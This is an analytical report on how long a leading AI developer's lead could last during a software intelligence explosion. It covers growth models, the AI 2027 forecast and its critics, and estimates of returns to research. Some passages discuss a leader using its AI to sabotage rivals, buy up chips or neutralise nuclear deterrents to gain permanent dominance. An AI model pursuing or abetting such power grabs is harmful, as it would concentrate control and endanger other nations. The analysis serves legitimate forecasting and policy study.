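Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 years of AI progress has two parts. The first is the gap between the calculations needed to train the first automated researcher (about 10^28) and those in a human lifetime of learning (about 10^24). If the AI and the human work equally well per calculation once trained, AI training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matches the brain.

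The second part asks how far software could go beyond the brain. Davidson and Houlden list seven possible gains, which multiply together.

| Advantage over human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data (a brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points) | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
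| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

The product runs from about 7,000 to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden thought the top figure was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10 factors of ten. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten from the first part gives a total of 6 to 16, and each one equals about a year of progress at the recent pace.

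The range is therefore a set of guesses, and its upper end was lowered by a factor of 10,000 on judgement alone. Past improvements give little support for gains this large. The biggest that the research organisation Epoch AI reported was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. If the limit is further away, the leader can accelerate for longer and open a larger gap, but the gap can still close afterwards.

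### How the gap closes

A leader slows down well before it reaches the ceiling because r falls as software improves. In the simulation's median run, software progress returns to its pre-automation pace after about two and a half years, when the project has made only about 6 of the 11 years of progress available. A rival with the same chips that starts 12 months later and receives no leaks is 4.4 years of progress behind when it automates its research. The gap shrinks to 1.4 years of progress 12 months after that, and to half a year of progress after 24 months. In effective compute, the leader is ahead by factors of about 25,000, 27 and 3 at those three points.

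The two-project model shows why. When the leader stops at the ceiling, its growth term disappears from the equation, which leaves

dx/dt = −(follower's own growth) − δx

Both remaining terms shrink the gap. The feedback strength can change how fast the follower grows, but it can no longer widen the lead.

Suppose the leader's software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year and abruptly stops growing when the follower is 12 months behind. The leader's software is then ten times as efficient as the follower's. The table gives the months until it is only twice as efficient (before the slash) and the months until the lead is gone (after the slash), assuming the follower's own research keeps a constant pace.

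| Follower's own research | No leaks | Leaks halve the gap yearly | Leaks halve the gap quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the leader's was | 8 / 12 | 6 / 9 | 3 / 6 |
| 38% as fast (a fifth of the compute, λ = 0.6) | 22 / 32 | 10 / 18 | 4 / 9 |
| None | never | 21 / never | 5 / never |

So a tenfold advantage lasts roughly half a year to two and a half years if the follower does any serious research. If the leader keeps every secret, the "no leaks" column applies, and the lead over an equally well-equipped rival lasts only three months longer than it would with yearly halving. In practice the follower would also slow down near the ceiling, so a small part of the lead would last longer than the table shows.

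Starting with a much larger lead helps little, because leakage keeps halving the logarithm of the lead. With leakage alone, a thousandfold lead falls to tenfold after 19 months if the logarithm halves yearly, and after 5 months if it halves quarterly. For a millionfold lead, the times are 31 months and 8 months.

Once both sides have the best possible software, only the difference in chips remains. A leader with five times the follower's compute then has five times the effective compute for as long as it keeps that ratio. A factor of five is about eight months of progress at the recent pace. If the follower is a coalition with more chips, the leader ends up behind.

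### What extra compute is worth when software is equal

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) studies almost this situation. It compares a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model with a frontier developer that starts with the same budget but raises it about 3.6-fold every year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and better algorithms multiply the value of each calculation by 2.8.

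They measured the result by loss, the error a language model makes when it predicts the next piece of a text. It follows a scaling law:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective training compute, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable error, so the frontier developer gradually has less room to improve, while the meek one still has plenty. Under this formula, the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, the frontier developer is spending about 340,000 times as much as the meek one, but the gap is less than half its peak size. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. Halting the growth of frontier spending after five years made little difference.

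The result assumes that both developers have the same algorithms from the first day, so the software gap in the two-project model is zero throughout. It therefore can't show whether a leader that hoards its ideas will lose its lead. It also relies on progress that ends at the software ceiling. If only chips keep improving, at 1.4 times a year, convergence still happens, but the same formula puts the peak at about eight years instead of three.

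Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their argument holds for AI that learns by trial and error or from data it generates itself, because the argument assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They also warned that tiny differences in loss may correspond to large differences in ability, especially in contests where each side looks for situations its opponent can't handle. Their evidence from real models was mixed. Models that cost little to run had come close to the best ones on a test of academic knowledge, but among models of a fixed size the gap looked constant or growing.

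*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that whether a lead lasts depends on how performance is measured. It proves that two developers' scores eventually converge on any measure with an upper bound, such as a test marked out of 100, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. On a measure without an upper bound, their scores converge only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The length of task that an AI can complete appears to rise much faster than that, so the gap on this measure persists.

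In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat any human player, so more compute adds nothing against humans, but a stronger engine may still beat the phone. The value of the fivefold compute advantage that survives a software plateau also depends on the task. By the scaling law above, it lowers avoidable error by only 22%, which matters little on tasks that both sides do almost perfectly but could decide a winner-takes-all contest. Fogelson and colleagues note that the reward in such a contest could always go to the developer with more compute, however small its advantage.

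Whether a remaining compute lead is decisive therefore depends on what the follower needs. Equal software is probably enough if the follower only needs to cross a threshold, for instance to keep a working nuclear deterrent, but it may not be enough if the follower has to win battles against the leader's newest systems.

### Whether the follower catches up in time

Davidson's hope that followers could catch up once the explosion slowed down depends on timing. He and Kokotajlo also argued about timing in the discussion of Forethought's post on outgrowing the world. Davidson thought followers would get equally good AI, either because someone had caught up or because the leader had sold them access.

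Kokotajlo thought that any copying would come too late. In *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast he co-wrote, a project six months behind still does not have AI as good as top human researchers when AI has made the leader's algorithmic progress 100 times faster. Even later, he estimated, the follower's research would be roughly 100 times slower than the leader's. If a follower copied a product within a month or two, the leader would probably have replaced it already.

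He accepted that trailing countries could catch up, or almost, if many years of industrial growth followed the software explosion. But he expected the explosion and the industrial growth to overlap. In that case, by the time the follower had closed a six-month gap, the leader would own more than half of the world economy, weighted by its usefulness for further growth, and could cut the follower off.

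He first imagined Israel six months ahead with 5% of the world's compute, and the United States with more than ten times as much. He dropped this example mid-argument because the United States "would actually catch up pretty fast with that compute advantage", and instead supposed that the United States simply needed six more months. So although he expects a short lead to be decisive, he thought a tenfold disadvantage in compute could undo it.

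Davidson agreed that a leader could outgrow the world if it gained over half of all physical capital within six months of the explosion's end. He doubted anyone could know whether factories and robots would be doubling in less than three months by then. A later explosion would make such fast doubling more plausible, since robotics would have had longer to improve.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

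To stay ahead, a leader must turn its software advantage into one that does not leak, and do so before the follower catches up. Chips are the most direct choice, since a difference in compute remains after software plateaus. In Forethought's post, Davidson suggests that a leading company could buy up most of the world's AI chips, because its better demonstrations attract more investment or its algorithms get more out of each chip. In the two-project model, this lowers c. A leader that went from five times the follower's chips to twenty times would keep a twentyfold advantage after its software lead had gone.

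Overtaking the rest of the world in industry is harder. Davidson imagines a company that starts with $1 trillion of factories and machines and has to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. To do this in nine months, it must double its capital about once a month. With the windows from the worked example, it must double its capital every 20 days if the follower catches up in six months, every six weeks if that takes a year, and every nine weeks if it takes 18 months. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year immediately after AGI, which is far too slow for any of these windows.

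Davidson later decided that this was the wrong starting point, because the company would build its factories with the much better AI available at the end of the software explosion and would have had longer to experiment with robots. A commenter added that doublings could begin at 2.4 months each if the doubling time halved after every three doublings. After building a simple model, Davidson thought success most plausible with a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital and a robot population that doubles monthly, with the doublings still getting faster. He found success more plausible than before but would still bet against it.

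Davidson was pessimistic because, if the company falls short, the rest of the world would then have equally good AI and more physical capital. In its next doubling, the rest of the world would build more machines than the company ever had, learn more from building them, and pull ahead in technology as well. This assumes that manufacturing improves mainly through practice, which Davidson doubted because a smarter AI might learn more from each machine.

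The company would also need help from firms such as ASML. Davidson expected that bypassing ASML and going directly to its suppliers would take many months, because ASML had built its factories with many years of those suppliers' output. That delay could use up most of the window.

A leader could instead lengthen the window by holding its rivals back. A commenter in the same discussion, probably Kokotajlo again because Davidson refers to their other thread, agreed that rivals would catch up if left alone but expected the leader to interfere. The leader's AI could devise weapons or political manoeuvres within a few months. Inside one country, for example, the leading company could propose pooling everyone's compute in a single national project and arrange for its own AI to run on most of it. Davidson called the possibility of blocking rivals for years Kokotajlo's strongest argument. Sabotage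 slows the follower's own research as well as the leaks, so it could preserve a lead where secrecy alone would not.

Whole economies face technological limits too, not only software. Davidson points out that a country with 90% of world output would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and others would catch up. The leading country could make its share permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take far more than 60% of those resources.

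Economic size may not be enough for domination. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted that his post had overlooked this. He replied that a country that far ahead economically would also gain a massive technological lead, which would probably let it eventually destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. It would have to do so while its software was still well ahead, because a rival with equally good AI could improve its deterrent too.

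## Scenario forecasts, and what critics changed when they reran them

Kokotajlo's expectation that a follower six months behind would copy too late rests on the timetable in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario he wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Critics have since rerun the forecasts behind the scenario with other inputs. Nearly all of them changed the date when AI takes over research, but changing that date alone doesn't affect how far ahead the leader gets.

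### How a lag of months becomes a gap of years

The leader in the scenario is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. It widens its lead by using its own AI to speed up research, an effect the scenario expresses as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI, including the time spent on experiments. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. In 2027 it rises from 3 in January to 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

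If a follower takes the same path as OpenBrain, the gap between them equals the progress OpenBrain made during the follower's lag. AI 2027 doesn't give a figure for the gap, but its multipliers allow an estimate. The table assumes that the multiplier grows by a steady percentage between the stated months and stays at 50 from September to October. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, so if effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a normal year of algorithmic progress makes software about 3.2 times as efficient.

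| Month in 2027 | OpenBrain's multiplier | Lead over a rival 2 months behind | Lead over a rival 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 0.6 years of progress, 2 times | 1.5 years, 5 times |
| June | 10 | 1.2 years, 4 times | 2.5 years, 17 times |
| August | 25 | 2.7 years, 23 times | 4.7 years, 220 times |
| September | 50 | 4.7 years, 220 times | 7.4 years, 4,800 times |
| October | 50 | 7.2 years, 3,900 times | 11 years, 380,000 times |

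In the 2025 discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson estimated that a six-month lag in a takeoff like this one equals about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He thought this might amount to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are much smarter. Half a year of normal chip growth multiplies the software lead by 1.8, which brings the total lead in effective compute to a factor of about 8,600 in September and 670,000 in October. His estimate fits the scenario in October but is more than a hundred times too large for September.

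The October figures also require that enough improvements remain for the leader to find. In one example from a note to the scenario, human researchers would reach the limits after 5 to 10 more years, and AI with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days. With at most 10 years of human progress left, a gap of 11 years could never open.

Scott Alexander applied the same reasoning to freely available models in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He put the best of them a year or two behind the leading companies, and the scenario's intelligence explosion takes only about that long. When the leaders' AI passes human level, the freely available models are therefore only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025. He concludes that they can't check superintelligence.

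### What governs speed in the AI Futures Model

The authors set the scenario's multipliers partly by rough calculation and partly from surveys of AI researchers. To estimate how long the takeoff would last, they guessed how many years humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by the multiplier. In Lifland's example, a step that would take humans three years would take about seven months with an AI multiplier of 5. The calculation held the stock of chips constant.

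The AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 with a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model*. It has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends when AI matches the best human at "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it nears the limits of intelligence.

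Coding automation has a limited effect on takeoff speed, because a company that can write any program instantly still has to wait for its chips to run the experiments. Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour speeds up software progress only about 15-fold in the model. Better research taste gets more out of every experiment. He explains the resulting condition for a fast takeoff in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but conducted some months earlier.

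Progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips if M is greater than β. M is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that a tenfold gain in software efficiency brings through better research taste. β is the number of tenfold increases in cumulative research that the next tenfold gain in efficiency requires.

Suppose a tenfold gain in software efficiency produces AI that learns twice as much from each experiment, so M is 0.30. If the next tenfold gain requires 1.7 times as much cumulative research, β is 0.23 and progress accelerates. If it requires 2.5 times as much, β is 0.40 and progress slows. M plays the same role as λ in the two-project model, and β is the difficulty exponent, so M/β corresponds to r. The feedback in this loop comes from better judgement, whereas in Forethought's it comes from more copies of an AI researcher.

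Anyone can change the model's parameters on the project's website, where the five main sliders control those that most affect both the date of automation and the speed of the takeoff. In the project's own simulations, the takeoff sometimes lasts only months and sometimes stalls until more chips arrive. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chipmaking and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

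### The critics' reruns changed the date

Lifland credits Peter Johnson, and later a writer who uses the name titotal, with finding faults in the original timelines forecast. In a 2025 critique, titotal objected, among other things, to how the forecast projected the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete half the time. The original model gave a 45% weight to steady doubling and another 45% to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling took 90% as long as the one before. Lifland chose 90% because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

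This choice has a large effect on the date. Suppose the horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, AI reaches 100-hour tasks after 27 months and 10,000-hour tasks after 53. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches them after 20 and 30 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. That 40-month figure doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so choosing this curve largely fixes the date, regardless of how capable AI is today.

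Lifland defends the general shape of the curve. He argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. He accepts that the speed of the curve depends on intuition, and calls this an unavoidable problem until forecasters have a trend they can agree on. He told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which led to changes in the model, but had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. A note added to *AI 2027* in July 2025 made the median date for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later.

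The December 2025 model corrected a more serious mistake. The old model assumed that AI which doubled the speed of research would also double the speed of software progress, ignoring that improvements get harder to find. Lifland gives the extreme example of AI that could speed up today's research a million times but would still make very little progress if software were already close to its limits. Mainly because of this correction, the authors' median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later.

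The correction also reduced the speed-up from AI before coding is automated, so it affects any lead built in those years. The correction didn't affect the old takeoff estimate, which compared humans and AI working on the same problems at the same stage.

Two reruns of the newer model concern its equivalent of the 90% setting, a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this parameter alone could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. One reader who set it to 1, which keeps the difficulty of doublings constant, got 2042. METR's alternative model uses 8 parameters instead of 33.

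None of these reruns includes a new estimate of takeoff speed or of the lead. A lead could be just as large in 2049 as in 2028 if the takeoff were equally fast and the follower equally far behind.

The forecast date for an automated coder gives some indirect evidence about takeoff speed. Lifland expects a later automated coder to go with a slower takeoff, because both depend on how much capability each unit of compute and research yields. Critics who push the date back because progress is harder than the authors thought should therefore probably also expect a smaller lead, though they would have to rerun the takeoff to estimate how much smaller.

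The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added a method that relies less on the time horizon, though it too changes only the date. It starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI currently speeds up programmers by 2 times. He assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04 times, about the lowest value he considers, the date would be 2030.

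### Changes to the speed

Some of the authors' revisions do affect the takeoff. The August update simulates the training of the leading model, which makes the takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. After seeing early results from a test of AI research taste, Lifland changed his settings in ways that speed the takeoff up. He now assumes that AI's taste improves a little faster and that the best human researcher's taste is 4 times as good as the median researcher's, up from 3.7.

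Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, made a cruder adjustment to allow for unknown delays. In a quarter of his simulated runs, he required at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.

The authors also compared the scenario with events up to August 2026 and judged that real progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In the interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from the automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years. The equivalent step in the scenario takes nine months, from March to December 2027, although it starts from a slightly more demanding milestone.

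The next table shows how these slower takeoffs would change a six-month lead, with the scenario's path stretched over a longer period. The lead is measured when the leader's software reaches the level it has in September of the original scenario.

| Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Lead in years of algorithmic progress | Lead in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (the scenario) | 7.4 | 4,800 times |
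| 12 months (75% of its pace) | 6.7 | 2,300 times |
| 2 years (Lifland's median) | 5.0 | 310 times |
| 10 years (his 80th percentile) | 1.6 | 6 times |

On the scenario's path, halving the pace cuts the lead, measured in years of progress, by less than half, because progress keeps accelerating and most of the lead comes from the last few weeks. But the efficiency ratio is about fifteen times smaller under Lifland's own median, and a ten-year takeoff leaves a gap that extra chips could plausibly offset.

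### Changing the rival

The AI Futures Model simulates a single leading project, so users can't change anything about a rival. No published rerun of the model or the scenario appears to vary a rival's compute or the rate at which ideas leak to it. But the scenario contains enough numbers for a rough calculation.

In the AI 2027 scenario, by August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and the Chinese company DeepCent has 10%. DeepCent is two months behind, and its multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. The two-month lag is enough to explain this difference, since OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June. However, AI 2027 says DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace mainly because it lacks chips. If so, DeepCent is also slower than OpenBrain was in June, and its lag should grow.

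In the two-project model, a follower with compute share c does research at c^λ times the speed the leader had when its software was equally good. If nothing leaks, the follower's lag therefore grows by 1 − c^λ months every month, however high the multiplier is. At c = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, DeepCent works at 66% of OpenBrain's earlier speed, so its lag grows by about ten days a month. By October the lag should be closer to three months than to the two that the authors still give. It could grow more slowly if DeepCent uses a larger share of its chips for research than OpenBrain does.

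The scenario also includes a plan for the US government to give OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute to 50%. DeepCent's c would then be 0.2, and its lag would grow by 19 days a month.

Those other companies together hold about half of the world's compute, two and a half times as much as OpenBrain. If they pooled their chips and research instead, under the rule they would close a six-month lag in about eight months, slightly less than the nine months between a superhuman coder and superintelligence in the scenario. Pooling that much compute so quickly would be very hard, but it would let them gain on OpenBrain, which none of the critics' changes to the date would do.

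Leakage also affects the size of the lead. DeepCent was about six months behind in mid-2026 and got closer by stealing the weights of one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. According to the first table, a rival still six months behind in August would face a 220-fold software gap instead of 23-fold. After the theft, ordinary leakage could stop the lag from growing again. To hold the lag at two months in August, leaks would have to halve the gap about every seven months, close to the rate Gan assumed. But in the scenario, OpenBrain's security improves and the last Chinese spy is caught in August, so steady leakage at that rate is hard to count on.

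Lifland no longer thinks a single company is likely to be so far ahead, and considers a close race more likely. He told AXRP that the authors began writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be leading, and assumed that this would continue. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing such a basic feature would have meant rewriting the whole story. He thinks OpenAI was ahead mostly because it had started using much more compute than the others, and that the authors should have foreseen a close race if they could have guessed that compute would not stay concentrated.

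In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario with several competing AIs.

Lifland still expects winner-take-all effects to grow stronger as AI becomes very capable, even if the race is close now. Like Davidson, he thinks a leader only two months ahead in a fast takeoff might be able to buy chips from its rivals. He also thinks a government could favour one of several evenly matched companies and give it enough of an advantage to crush the others.

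## Estimates of the returns to software research

Forecasts of a software takeoff depend heavily on the returns to software research (r), which researchers estimate from past progress. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed the estimation methods for Epoch AI and applied them to several kinds of software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from those estimates in their March 2025 Forethought paper on automated research and adjusted them for AI that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips.

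### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. From 2012 to 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. They found that efficiency grew 1.45 times as fast as this count, which implies that the count doubled about every 13 months.

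At r = 1.45, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much new research as the one before. If AI did the research, each doubling would also double the number of researchers, so the next one would take about 20% less time.

The estimate of r depends on the growth rates of training efficiency and of the number of researchers. OpenAI found that training efficiency in the same field doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. With the same growth in researchers, r would be 0.8 and progress would slow.

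Dividing growth rates also works only when both rates have been steady for a long time. If the number of researchers never changed, the ratio would be infinite for any software that was still improving. Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish, a free chess program, to show how large the error can be. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time, and measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, and dividing the two gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about one in eight.

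### Estimates from a single observation

Chess has unusually good records, but for four other kinds of software Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. That was too little data to fit Jones's equation, which has three unknown constants and so needs at least four measurements of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, starting with a deliberately wide range for r (a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5) and updating it on the one average they had for each kind of software.

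Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, and its efficiency in the table refers to how little practice the AI needs. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints. The last column gives the probability that r exceeds 1, estimated by interpolating between the percentiles.

| Software | Efficiency doubles every | r by simple division | r, median (90% interval) | Probability that r exceeds 1 |
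|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | about 85% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | about 80% |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | over 95% |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | about 55% |

A field can have a high r and still improve slowly. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than image recognition but have a higher r, because the number of people working on them doubled only about every eight years.

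Erdil and colleagues argue that even a single observation narrows the range of estimates a great deal. For image recognition, the ends of the interval differ by a factor of 3, down from a factor of about 1,400. However, they warn that this narrowing assumes Jones's equation is right, which a single observation can't test. The estimate also depends on the starting assumptions. One of them sets how fast software should have improved at first, and the method tends to attribute any slower progress to diminishing returns, which lowers r.

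A longer data series doesn't always give a more precise estimate. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to 66 years of American productivity and research effort and got an r of about 0.25. But the two had risen so closely together that the series was worth only about three independent observations. The fit couldn't rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

When input and output rise together like this, the data may be enough to estimate r but not λ and β separately. This is a problem for forecasting a race, because λ matters separately from r. For image recognition, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Only the chess data gave a reasonably precise value, about 0.39, close to Davidson's median of 0.4. But the input in that case was computer tests, so the estimate may be weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers.

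### How Forethought adjusted the estimates

Forethought gave image recognition more weight than the other four kinds of software because it is closer to today's leading AI. It also cited a preliminary Epoch analysis suggesting that r was at least as high for language models. For algorithms of all kinds, it roughly estimated an r of about 4, because the median class of algorithm had become 28% more efficient each year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates had grown about 7% a year.

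This last figure is fragile because close to half of the classes had hardly improved, so a slightly different selection could have moved the median, and with it r, close to zero. Forethought itself advised treating the estimate with particular caution.

Forethought then raised its estimates for two reasons. First, developers improve a model after its main training run, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and these gains multiply those from better training. Anthropic had informally estimated that such improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about as much as better training algorithms. Forethought judged that counting them might double r. Second, measures of efficiency partly miss new abilities, and counting these might double r again. Its best guess was then that r is roughly 1 to 4.

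As evidence that this was not outlandish, Forethought cited Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips. It conceded that these were probably somewhat high, because they include savings that came from larger factories and more practice rather than from research.

Finally, Forethought lowered the range to about 0.5–2 to account for fixed compute. Without more chips, automated researchers can't run as many experiments. Past increases in computing power also let researchers try algorithms that had not worked at a smaller scale, and a fixed stock of chips would end this source of easy discoveries. Forethought expected fixed compute to slow progress less if improvements could come from prompting and better tools instead of large experiments.

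On these grounds, it put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming full automation, constant hardware and no human intervention. It gave this estimate with hesitation, in case readers attached too much weight to it. The caution was sensible, because the possible fourfold increase in r and the halving of r both rest on judgement. The data for image recognition suggest that r is probably above 1, but that would no longer be likely if r were halved, unless something else raised it.

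Most of the estimates also measure the compute needed to train AI, whereas the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run it, which determines how many automated researchers fit on the chips. Forethought replied that the two have improved at similar rates. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, efficiency doubled every 15 months for running the systems and every 16 months for training them. More efficient training also lets developers build larger and more capable models, which might help research more than extra copies would.

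Forethought expects r to be higher if research is automated sooner, because r must fall as software nears its limits. A forecaster who expects automation later should therefore be less confident that r will still exceed 1 by then.

### What counts as research input

Counting the papers or researchers in one field misses ideas from other fields. A count of language researchers, for example, leaves out work on image recognition, which contributed much to the residual connections that let information skip layers in language models. A wider count would probably grow more slowly, because young fields start with very few people, and slower growth in input means a higher r.

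The estimate of r also depends on whether the input includes compute. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers tried combining OpenAI's staff and compute into one research input. Since late 2022, staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. With compute weighted at two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, so r is just under 1.

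Had they counted only staff, the same efficiency gains would have given an r of 1.3. The assumed speed of software progress matters about as much:

- With Forethought's six-month doubling time, the combined input gives an r of 1.2.
- Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute it takes to match GPT-2's training error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. This is a doubling about every nine months, which gives an r of 0.8. They add that a fuller measure would also count improvements in what models can do.

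All these values apply when compute keeps growing. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour grows, and under Epoch's weights doubling labour raises research input by just 26%. This cuts the effective r to a third of its value, or about 0.3 to 0.4 for the combined input. The same cut lowers the median for image recognition to about 0.5. Forethought cut r by only half for the same problem, and this difference alone can determine whether an estimate is above or below 1.

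Measuring research input by one company's staff and spending also leaves out academic research. If the true input had only doubled each year, r would have been 1.6 before any reduction to account for a fixed supply of chips.

Epoch's researchers concluded that more statistics of this kind would not resolve the disagreement, and called for experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign different compute budgets to researchers and compare how many improvements they find. It could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. It could also measure how much software progress comes from better data, which automated researchers might find harder to produce than better code. Epoch's researchers acknowledged that tests at the scale of the best models would be too expensive for almost everyone outside the leading companies.

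They also doubted that Jones's equation applies to an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow a few percent a year, but a software explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but in reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

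Forethought defends the form of its equation by arguing that similar relationships have held over very long ranges elsewhere. The costs of transistors and solar panels fell steadily for decades as cumulative production grew by several orders of magnitude. But these trends reflect production as well as research, and neither grew a thousandfold in a year. Forethought calls the form of the equation one of the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

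### How strong the feedback is in 2026

An estimate of r describes what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without growth in human labour or compute.

Their condition adds two effects of a 1% improvement in software efficiency. The improvement makes the next one harder or easier to find, and it makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects together raise the rate of improvement by more than 1%. In Jones's equation with β = 0.5, the first effect contributes 0.5%, so the second must contribute more than 0.5%.

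To put numbers on this, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculated that each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. At 9%, research productivity doubles every eight points, rather than the five it would take at 15%.

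With β = 0.5, better AI now contributes about 0.3%, so the total is 0.8%. The effect of better AI would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to bring the total to 1%. This doesn't contradict an r above 1, because people still do much of the research. If r were 1.2 after full automation, a feedback strength of about 0.6 today would mean that AI now provides about half the feedback it would provide then.

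The 9% figure depends heavily on engineers' reports, which may be too generous, and faster coding only partly speeds up research. If the true figure were 5%, the effect would have to triple. But the effect has been growing, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Overall progress could also speed up before then, because companies keep adding staff and chips.

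A company's own figures on automation need similar care. Anthropic's 26% estimate for its AI is a share of research work, and the speed-up could be much smaller. Forethought notes that if AI did 95% of the tasks, people could concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would then get 20 times as much effort. By the same arithmetic, a 26% share gives the remaining tasks only 1.35 times as much. The multiple rises to 2 at a 50% share and 5 at 80%, so equal increases in the share would produce larger and larger gains.

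Cunningham and colleagues list the data that AI companies could publish to improve these estimates. The most important are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

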